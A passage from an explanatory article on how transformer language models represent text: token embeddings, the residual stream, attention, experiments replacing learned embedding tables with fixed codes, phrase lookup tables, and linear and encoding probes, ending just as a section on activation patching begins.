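# Learned Representations and Embeddings in Transformer Language Models

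## How a transformer turns text into vectors and back

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It produces answers, essays and computer programs by repeating this step. The GPT, Claude and Llama models are all decoder-only transformers, meaning that they predict each word or piece of a word only from the text before it.

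People control language models mainly by writing prompts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a prompt as a string that a user passes to a model to make it do something useful. Builders, who make products or systems on top of existing language models, mostly work the same way. They write a system prompt, a block of instructions that their software adds before the user's text without showing it. Inside the model, the text is represented as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and arithmetic turns these into other vectors. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the vectors that the model computes while processing a given text. It leaves the weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Since prompts work by changing numbers inside the model, it is puzzling that so few people who want to steer a model work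 with those numbers directly.

### Vectors, dot products and cosines

The vector (2, 1) has two entries, or dimensions, and can be pictured as an arrow on graph paper that ends two squares to the right and one square up from where it starts. Language models use vectors with hundreds of entries or, in large models, tens of thousands. Vectors that long are impossible to picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

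Two operations on vectors come up constantly. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so (2, 1) · (3, −1) = 6 − 1 = 5. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, and zero when the arrows stand at right angles. It also grows with the length of the arrows, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Cosine similarity takes length out of the comparison:

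cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The result is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes three words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur within four words of them in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine between "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, and between "digital" and "information" it is 0.996, even though "information" is far more frequent than "digital". People use the same formula to compare vectors inside a language model, although the entries of those vectors, unlike these counts, generally have no labelled meaning.

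### From text to the first vectors

A transformer first cuts text, such as "Thanks for all the", into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which the model reads and writes text. Common English words are mostly single tokens. Other languages often need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

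Each token has a number, its place in the vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the four tokens have the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model uses these numbers to look up rows in a table, the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Row 5 is the token embedding of "thanks" and row 4000 is that of "for". Each row is a vector with *d* entries, and *d* was 512 in the original transformer of 2017. Training usually sets the entries in this table along with all the other weights, though some researchers have tried fixed tables. Either way, the lookup does not depend on context, so a token gets the same row in every text.

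A token gets the same row of the embedding table wherever it appears in the text, even though word order matters. The simplest remedy is a second table with one vector for each position, which the model adds to the token embeddings entry by entry. Every training text has a first position, but far fewer have a thirty-thousandth, so the vectors for late positions get little training. The original transformer instead computed its position vectors from sine and cosine waves, and other designs account for the distance between two tokens later, in the attention step.

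The phrase has now become four vectors, one for each token.

### Layers that add to a running sum

At each position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the vector just described. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. They think of it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

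The layers come in pairs, and a pair is known as a block. With *x* for the running vector at one position, a block does this:

m = x + Attention(norm(x))

x′ = m + FeedForward(norm(m))

The "norm" is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by amounts learned in training. The layer receives this rescaled copy, and the sum itself is unchanged. Since *x′* has as many entries as *x*, any number of blocks can be stacked. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 blocks, so at two updates per block, every starting vector is updated 192 times.

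Attention is the only step at which one position receives anything from another. Consider the fourth token, "the". At each position the model multiplies the vector by three matrices (grids of weights that turn one vector into another) and obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at position 4 with the key at each of positions 1 to 4 and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which keeps the scores from growing too large for stable training:

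score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

A function called softmax turns the four scores into weights. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the resulting vectors. It then multiplies the sum by another matrix to bring it back to *d* entries, and adds the result to the residual stream at position 4.

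An attention layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 entries each. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's, and they separate two functions that the usual equations combine. Queries and keys determine which position the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives.

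The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it from 512 entries to 2,048, sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that narrows it to 512 again. Without the zeroing step, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the wider middle would add nothing. All positions share the same feed-forward weights within a layer, and each layer has its own.

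### One word, two activations

The word "bank" shows what all this adding achieves. Jurafsky and Martin mention a walk along a pond, where "bank" must mean the edge of the water. Here is a pair of sentences in that spirit:

- She sat by the pond and looked at the bank
- She took out a loan and looked at the bank

"Bank" is the tenth word in both sentences. If every word is one token, the lookup returns the same row of the table for "bank" in both, and the position vector is also the same, so the two residual streams at position 10 start out identical. They diverge in the first attention layer, where the query from "bank" is still the same but is compared with different keys and retrieves different values, from "pond" in one sentence and from "loan" in the other. Later layers therefore work on different activations for "bank", although both began as the same token embedding.

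In a decoder-only model, however, each position can use context only from its left. The model blocks all later positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the consequence with two sentences, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." The sentences are identical up to and including "it", so the activation at "it" is the same in both, and it may well carry information about both the chicken and the road. The vectors can reflect which one was meant only from "tired" or "wide" onward.

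### Back to text

After the last block, the model normalises once more and uses only the vector at the final position to predict the next token. In "Thanks for all the", this is the vector for "the". The unembedding matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with a token's column is that token's score, or logit. Softmax, also used in attention, turns the scores into probabilities. The model can then output the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

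The model adds the new token to the text and predicts the next one from the longer text. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", compared with 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". After "all" is added, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

Many models save memory by reusing the embedding table, transposed, as the unembedding. Despite its name, unembedding does not reverse the lookup, even when the two share a table. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers and passes each token embedding straight to the unembedding. If unembedding reversed the lookup, the model would predict "Barack" after "Barack", but training rewards a high score for "Obama".

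Because the final vector is a sum, the scores are also sums. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write each score as the contribution of the starting vector plus one contribution from every attention head and every feed-forward layer. We can therefore calculate how much a given layer directly added to the score of "fish", although the last normalisation complicates this slightly because it rescales the total by an amount that depends on all the parts.

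### A model small enough to compute by hand

This example uses a language with only three tokens, "bank", "water" and "money", and a model whose vectors have two entries. It omits position and normalisation. The text so far is "water bank", and the token embedding of "bank" is (1, 1). The unembedding columns are (0.5, 0.5) for "bank", (1, 0) for "water" and (0, 1) for "money".

Without any layers, the final vector for "bank" is (1, 1). Its dot product with each of the three columns is 1, so softmax gives every token a probability of one third.

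Now let one attention layer draw on "water" at the position before and produce the update (1, −1). The residual stream becomes (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), and the scores change:

| Token | Score from the embedding | Score from the update | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| water | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| money | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.09 |

The probabilities are *e*¹ ≈ 2.72, *e*² ≈ 7.39 and *e*⁰ = 1, each divided by their total of 11.11. If the text had been "money bank", the layer might have produced (−1, 1). The stream would then be (0, 2), and "money" rather than "water" would have the probability of 0.67. A large model uses the same arithmetic to get from vectors to its next token, with more entries and many more updates.

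In this example, anyone with access to the running model could also leave "water" out of the text, add (1, −1) to the vector directly, and get the same probabilities.

### Three things called an embedding

People in the field use "embedding" for three different objects, which causes much confusion. The token embedding is the token's row in the input table. In the toy model, the row for "bank" is (1, 1), whatever the surrounding text.

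Many writers also speak of "contextual embeddings". Jurafsky and Martin use the term for vectors that vary with a word's context. These are activations, such as (2, 0) after "water" and (0, 2) after "money". Elhage and colleagues avoid the word "embedding" for vectors in the residual stream, partly because it suggests that each vector describes the token at its position. Much of the vector may have to do with other tokens. Near the top of the stack, it usually has more to do with the next token, since the model is trained to predict it.

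Finally, a text embedding is one vector for a whole passage, which can be anywhere from a sentence to several pages long. It comes from a model trained to give passages with similar content vectors with high cosine similarity, and search systems rely on it. This is the kind of embedding builders know best, and the kind they normally receive when they request "embeddings" from a model provider. Text embeddings don't give builders access to the activations of the model that writes the answers.

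## What the token embedding table stores and whether it must be learned

The lookup at the start of a transformer gives each token its own row in the embedding table, so later layers can distinguish "pond" from "loan". The row also holds coordinates that training can adjust without changing any other token's. Identifying a token requires little information, since sixteen binary digits are enough to number 65,536 tokens. Nearly all of the table's size comes from the adjustable coordinates. A model could in principle do without them if its layers can learn everything they need about a token from an arbitrary label.

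### The size of the table

*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and vectors of 2,048 entries, so the table holds 49,152 × 2,048 = 100,663,296 parameters. These take up 192 MiB at two bytes each and make up 5.56% of a model with 1.81 billion parameters.

The embedding table's share of a model's parameters varies widely, because the table grows with the vocabulary and the layers do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) lists the dimensions of six public models. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and a vector of 1,152 entries for each, so its table has about 302 million parameters, close to a third of the model. DeepSeek-V3's table is about three times as large, at 927 million parameters, but makes up only 0.14% of the model's 671 billion.

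The unembedding adds as many parameters as the input table, unless the model ties the two by reusing the input table at the output. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B do this, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 keep separate tables because the second table is a small share of their total parameters.

With tying, the output side adjusts the vector of every token in the vocabulary at each training step, because softmax gives every token some probability. The input side adjusts only the rows of tokens that occur in the text. Shravan cites research by Lopardo and colleagues, who found that a shared table ends up more like the output matrix of a comparable untied model than that model's input table.

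### Where the geometry comes from

The rows usually start as random numbers. By the end of training, tokens with related uses tend to have similar rows. The standard explanation, which is older than the transformer, is that words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, learns vectors by going through a large body of text. It raises the dot product of the vectors of words that occur within a few places of each other, and lowers the dot product for randomly drawn pairs. GloVe, which followed in 2014, counts how often each pair of words occurs together and then fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts.

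These vectors became famous for an arithmetical trick. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result lies close to "queen". The difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same arrow as the difference between "man" and "woman". (The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions in activation space, generalises this idea.)

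Analogies appear in word2vec embeddings even though the model isn't trained to produce them. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives them from word statistics. Its theory treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes and assumes that two words' attributes determine how often they occur together.

In a version with two attributes, royalty and gender, suppose that two words that match in royalty occur together four times as often as chance would predict, and two that differ in royalty occur together a quarter as often as chance would predict. For gender, let the factors be 2 and ½. "King" and "queen" match in royalty but differ in gender, so they occur together 4 × ½ = 2 times as often as chance. For "king" and "man" the figure is ¼ × 2 = ½, and for "king" and "woman" it is ¼ × ½ = ⅛.

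Logarithms turn these products into sums. To base 2, the three figures become 1, −1 and −3. The following vectors have exactly these dot products, with 1.41 standing for the square root of 2:

king = (1.41, 1)

queen = (1.41, −1)

man = (−1.41, 1)

woman = (−1.41, −1)

King − man + woman is then (1.41 + 1.41 − 1.41, 1 − 1 − 1) = (1.41, −1), which is "queen". Any method that fits dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts will produce vectors with this arrangement, because it is already present in the counts.

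The full theory also explains some odd earlier observations. Analogies work better with the logarithms of the co-occurrence ratios than with the ratios themselves. They also still work when researchers delete from the corpus every word pair that exemplifies the relation. The second result makes sense if the vectors for "king" and "queen" depend on how each word occurs with thousands of others.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to taxonomies. WordNet is a lexical database that arranges words in a tree, with "dog" under the more general "animal". On average, words occur together less often the further apart they are in the tree, and the paper derives the layout of word2vec vectors from this decline. Vectors with more dimensions can capture finer patterns in the co-occurrence counts.

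GloVe answered about 75% of the questions correctly on the usual analogy test, but under 30% on a larger and more balanced test that Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published in 2016, with 99,200 questions in 40 categories. The usual scoring also raises results by excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the nearest vector to king − man + woman is often "king" itself. The theory gives a reason to expect uneven results. The arithmetic works only if the two pairs differ in the same attribute and that attribute affects the counts in the same way for both, and royalty and gender meet these conditions unusually well.

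Both theories concern methods that learn directly from co-occurrence. They may apply only partly to transformers, because a transformer learns its table while it learns to predict the next token, with many layers between the table and the prediction.

Real tables do contain some of this structure. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) averaged the input rows of the tokens in a large set of stories about different emotions, using the table of Gemma 2 27B and none of its layers. The averages for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960. These averages cover whole stories rather than the single rows for the two words, and stories about fear will share much of their vocabulary anyway. The layers had to compute another signal that was mostly missing from the averages, where its correlation was 0.179, compared with 0.668 in the activations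 at layer 31.

Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of individual rows in six public models. In DeepSeek-V3, the closest rows to "run" belong to variants such as "Run", ".run" and "run" with a space in front. "Running", "runner" and "ran" are not among them. Across twenty test words, about half of the five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. The sample is small, but the pattern held for models from 135 million to 671 billion parameters. Much of what a table stores therefore seems to be which tokens are spellings of the same word. This is useful to a model because the vocabulary gives "run" and "Run" unrelated numbers.

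### Under-trained tokens

Training improves an input row only when its token appears in the text, and some tokens rarely appear. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and then train the model on another. If a string is common in the first collection but rare in the second, it gets its own token, but that token's row gets almost no training.

The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in 2023 that when asked to repeat it, ChatGPT answered with the word "distribute". Similar tokens led GPT-3 models to evade the question or insult the user.

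The row of such a token stays near its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training method steadily reduces unused weights, and no layer has learned to use it. The token's output vector does change during training. Every step lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next, so the output vectors of tokens that never come next all drift in much the same direction. To repeat the token, the model would have to recognise its row and give a high score to its output vector, and it has not been trained to do either. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo used these traces in the weights to find suspect tokens automatically, then checked those tokens by prompting the models to repeat them.

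An under-trained token still has a row that differs from every other row, so the row still identifies it. The model may fail on the token because the row's coordinates never became meaningful or because the layers never learned the token. Distinguishing these explanations requires a model whose embedding rows stay fixed but whose tokens all occur in training.

### Fixed codes in place of a learned table

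Bochkov compared five decoder-only transformers, each trained from scratch on educational web pages for 100 billion next-token predictions. One has an ordinary learned input table, and the other four use each token's number, written in binary, as its input vector.

Take the vocabulary in which "thanks" is token 5 and "for" is token 4000. Starting from the ones digit, their sixteen-digit codes are:

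thanks = 1010000000000000

for = 0000010111110000

The model repeats each token's 16-bit code 128 times to fill the 2,048 entries of the residual stream. These two codes have no 1s in common, so the dot product of their vectors is zero. This results from how the tokens happen to be numbered and has nothing to do with the words. Each token's code stays the same throughout training.

One of the four fixed-code models uses the plain codes. Another scrambles them with a fixed, reversible rule, to test whether the original numbering matters. A third keeps the plain codes and uses about two-thirds of the saved parameters for a 25th block. The fourth rescales the codes, because a plain code with eight 1s enters the residual stream with a length of 32, compared with about 0.9 for a newly initialised learned row.

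Bochkov tested the models on several standard benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, and in PIQA, the better of two ways to do an everyday task. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage without answer choices.

| Input | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
| Plain codes | 52.40 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
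| Scrambled codes | 51.44 | 71.16 | 42.29 |
| Plain codes, extra block | 52.85 | 70.46 | 42.85 |
| Rescaled codes | 53.34 | 71.49 | 44.52 |

All four fixed-code models beat guessing, which would give 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on PIQA, so they learned a good deal of English from labels that carry no meaning. The learned table still scores higher in every column. Its 1.2-point lead over the rescaled codes on PIQA may be noise, since it is about one standard error of either score, but its leads on HellaSwag and LAMBADA are several times the standard error.

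After 48 billion predictions, less than half of the training, the model with the learned table already scored 54.24% on HellaSwag and 71.60% on PIQA. None of the fixed-code models reached either score by the end of training. On LAMBADA, the learned table's lead over the rescaled codes grew from about 1.5 points to 3.2 with more training.

All five models scored near chance on two benchmarks, so those scores cannot be used to compare fixed codes with learned embeddings. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, the models scored between 24.7% and 26.2%, where guessing gives 25%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, they scored between 18% and 22%, where guessing gives 20%.

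Each of the five models was trained once, with one random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The standard errors account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so the ranking among the four fixed-code models deserves little weight. The finding that all four do worse than the learned-table model on HellaSwag and LAMBADA is more reliable, though it still depends on one run of the learned model.

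Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), a smaller study, did repeat its runs, with three seeds for each kind of input. Its models have 32 layers and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and they trained on 16 to 17 billion tokens. Removing the table takes away 67 million of 537 million parameters, about an eighth. Average perplexity (*e* raised to the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better) was 2.44 with a learned table, 2.36 with plain codes and 2.39 with scrambled codes, although the models with scrambled codes had slightly less training. Runs with the same kind of input differed by 4.5% to 4.8%, more than the 3.3% between the averages for the learned table and plain codes. The small study therefore shows no harm from fixed codes, and no reliable benefit either. Since the two studies differ in model size, vocabulary, data and length of training,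 it is hard to say why fixed codes do worse only in the larger one.

Transformers of this size don't need adjustable input rows to learn to complete passages and choose sensible continuations. Adjustable rows are still useful, because the larger models did worse without them. The two studies provide little evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or about abilities that none of the tested models had.

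When the embedding table is fixed and stores each token as a sixteen-digit binary code, the first weight matrix learns one vector for each digit and can only add up the vectors whose digits are 1. The code for "Thanks" has two 1s, so the token gets the sum of two vectors. To respond to one particular token, the model must recognize its combination of digits, which takes the nonlinear steps in the layers above. Some of the early computation presumably goes into rebuilding what a learned table would have supplied directly.

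The fixed-code models also kept a full, trainable output table, with 2,048 learned numbers for each of their 49,152 tokens. The experiments therefore show that a model can work without learned input vectors, but not whether it could work without learned token vectors altogether. Fixed codes save little in a tied model, which still has to store the shared matrix for the output.

### Codes that carry the spelling

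A token's number in binary is about as uninformative as an input can be, but fixed inputs can also encode what the token looks like. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), Bochkov drew each token as a small bitmap of its characters, compressed the image into a vector and kept the vector fixed during training. Models with half a billion parameters trained about as smoothly with these vectors as with a trainable table.

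The paper also makes the stronger claim that the frozen pictures improve reasoning, citing an MMLU score of 22.29 for one model that used them and 11.37 for its counterpart with trainable embeddings. Both scores are below the 25 expected from guessing. A model that scores far below chance on multiple-choice questions probably has trouble with the answer format, so the gap is poor evidence about reasoning. The similar training curves are better evidence, but they support only the conclusion that the model can learn from fixed inputs.

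Shravan's Kronecker embeddings represent each token using the bytes of its text. There are 256 possible bytes, and the method records up to 32 positions, giving 256 × 32 = 8,192 combinations of byte and position. A token becomes a vector of 8,192 entries, nonzero only for the combinations it contains, and a learned matrix converts this vector to the model's width. For a model of width 4,096, the matrix has about 34 million parameters, compared with 537 million for a learned table of 131,072 tokens.

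Two tokens get similar codes when they have the same letters in the same places. The codes for "separate" and the misspelling "seperate" match in seven of eight places and have a cosine of 0.88. "Run" and "RUN" match only in their first byte, and "run" and "RUN" match in none, although a learned table puts them close together. "Compute" and "commute" have nearly identical codes, so the layers have to use context to tell them apart.

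Shravan trained GPT-2-style models, with 124 million parameters in the standard version, on 2.5 billion tokens. Over three seeds, Kronecker inputs gave a loss 2.5% lower than the ordinary table. After a single-character typing error, the most probable next token stayed the same for 55.5% of 110 prompts with Kronecker inputs, compared with 47.3% with the ordinary table. The comparison is flawed because the baseline ties its input and output tables, which a Kronecker model can't do. The Kronecker model therefore has a separate output matrix and more trainable parameters in total, and part of the gain may come from untying.

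### Larger lookup tables

Although a small model can manage without a learned input table, large developers have been adding more tables because lookups take almost no computation. The model reads only the rows it needs, however many the table has. By contrast, Bochkov's extra block added computation at every token. It brought the fixed-code model to within 2% of the learned model's parameter count, but the fixed-code model still trailed by nearly five points on HellaSwag.

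Google's small Gemma models have per-layer embeddings, which give every token an additional short vector for each layer. Raschka explains in *per layer embeddings* that, after attention and the feed-forward layer, the current activation scales each entry of the token's extra vector. The model then projects the result to the width of the residual stream and adds it. The extra vector is the same in every text, but this scaling makes its effect depend on context.

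The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 2,340 million parameters for the per-layer embeddings in the smallest Gemma 4 model, compared with 400 million for the ordinary embedding table and 1,870 million for the weight matrices of all the layers together. With 262,000 tokens and 35 layers, the per-layer embeddings hold roughly 256 numbers per token per layer. A phone can keep these tables in storage and fetch the few rows it needs. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* describes an earlier model with over 5 billion parameters that can run with 1.91 billion in working memory, partly for this reason and partly because it can skip the weights for images and sound.

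It is harder to establish whether the tables improve the answers, and Raschka remarks that we have to take Google's word for it. Another result from Google suggests that they may not. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) adapted a Gemma 4 model to produce a single vector for a text, image or recording. They removed the separate per-layer table and computed each layer's extra vector from the ordinary token embedding, which made the model more efficient and improved its performance. Stored knowledge may be less useful for comparing passages than for answering questions, so the result may not hold for Gemma 4 itself.

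There is stronger evidence for DeepSeek's Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of the ordinary table, which has rows only for single tokens. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the lookup returns the row for "Wales". The paper reproduces earlier research on one model, which found that the activation at that token first represented the country, then a royal title, and only by the sixth layer Diana. Engram looks up the last two tokens as a unit, and also the last three.

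A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 16 billion possible pairs, too many to give each its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence of token numbers into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row number, so the model does eight lookups with different functions and joins the results. It compares the combined result with the current activation to compute a gate between 0 and 1, which scales what it adds to the residual stream. In examples from the paper, the gate is high at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". If a row doesn't fit the context, the gate can stay close to 0.

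Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens with the same computation per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative feed-forward networks and use only a few of them for any token. For the Engram version, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable networks in each layer and used the 5.7 billion parameters for lookup tables instead. The Engram version scored 60.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the other model, and 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, compared with 50.9%. In smaller trials, models did best when 20% to 25% of the parameters that are unused for a given token were moved into lookup tables. Moving most of them made the model worse.

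The gain in reasoning is surprising for a lookup table of phrases. Cheng and colleagues argue that lookups spare the early layers from assembling familiar phrases. In support of this, activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resemble those at about layer 12 of the comparison model. When they switched off the lookups in the trained model, it kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but 93% on a reading test that supplies the text. The model had never trained without its lookups, so some of the loss may be due to disruption rather than missing facts, but disruption alone would not explain why the two tests differ so much.

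Engram leaves the ordinary input table unchanged and adds its vectors in selected later layers. DeepSeek has since used it in a released model, with 196 billion parameters in lookup tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). *NGM* (2026) lists several related designs, including one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and proposes a version that builds its phrase vectors from a finished model's token embeddings without further training. Tables this large can be kept outside the graphics processor's limited memory because the token numbers alone determine which rows the model will need, so software can fetch those rows while the first layers are running. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

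## When a vector counts as a representation

In one model, the activation at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented a country and only later a person. An activation is a list of numbers, so a claim about what it represents needs a test. Machine learning researchers often call every activation a representation, which makes the claim true by definition. Yetman (2025) objects in *Representation in large language models* that the word then no longer identifies anything useful.

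Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information in its task, and if they can misrepresent it. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

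In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that this happens because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation is true only if three conditions hold. BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech, its classification must depend on that information, and the information must be wrong for "waltzes".

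### Decoding a property with a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation at "bank" carries information about which kind of bank is meant. She runs the model on several thousand sentences, saves the activation at "bank" from one layer, and labels each sentence "river" or "money". Keeping the language model's weights fixed, she fits a probe to most of the activation-label pairs and tests it on the rest.

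A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation *x* with a vector of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability:

P(river) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. In the toy model from the first section, the activation at "bank" was (2, 0) after "water" and (0, 2) after "money". With weights of (1, −1) and *b* = 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the probabilities of "river" are 0.88 and 0.12. For a property with more than two values, such as part of speech, the probe uses one weight vector per value and a softmax.

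The loss on the test sentences also limits how little information the activations can carry. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is the drop in uncertainty about Z that comes from seeing h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

No probe can have an expected loss below H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activations h are known. If half the sentences are about rivers, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a sentence is about rivers. A probe that fails is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might succeed.

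### Why high accuracy proves little

A vector can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink, because nobody relies on that information to navigate. Activations similarly carry information about almost everything in the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an encoding loses no information, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then be due to the probe rather than the model.

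Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

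| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it is far better at memorising random labels. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer may have scored higher only because it made individual words easier to identify.

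*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random tags don't behave like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always gets the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method was unusually selective. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task always comes from the probe alone. Low selectivity is a reason to be suspicious of a probe's result, but it does not prove that the activations lack the property.

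Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, on average by about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they had detected more than position.

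### Correlated properties and the encoding probe

Random labels don't help determine which of two correlated properties a probe detects. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the word instead.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the probe, using linear regression to reconstruct activations from known properties of the input. They measure how much variance in the activations this encoding probe leaves unexplained, then remove one group of properties, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance grows. If grammatical category added nothing to word identity, removing it would not make the reconstruction worse.

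In BERT, removing the grammatical properties made the reconstruction worse, even when information about the words was kept. Removing the word information had a larger effect. BERT's activations therefore vary with grammar in ways the words alone don't explain, at least as far as the chosen word vectors capture the words.

The method can also contradict what ordinary decoding probes suggest. Shen and colleagues tested wav2vec2, a transformer that processes speech. A decoding probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, which makes the speaker look more important. In the reconstruction, however, the speech sounds contributed more than the speaker. When they trained a version of the model to recognise speakers, its top layers varied almost entirely with the speaker. A decoding probe could still read speech sounds from those layers with some success, although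 the sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

A property's contribution also depends on how much detail the researchers use to describe it, so the rankings are approximate. More importantly, researchers only observe the activations when they use the encoding probe. A property might account for much of the variance in the activations without affecting the output, or account for little of it and still determine the output.

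### Changing an activation during a run

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activation that carries it and see what happens. The most common method is activation patching. Take two prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural:

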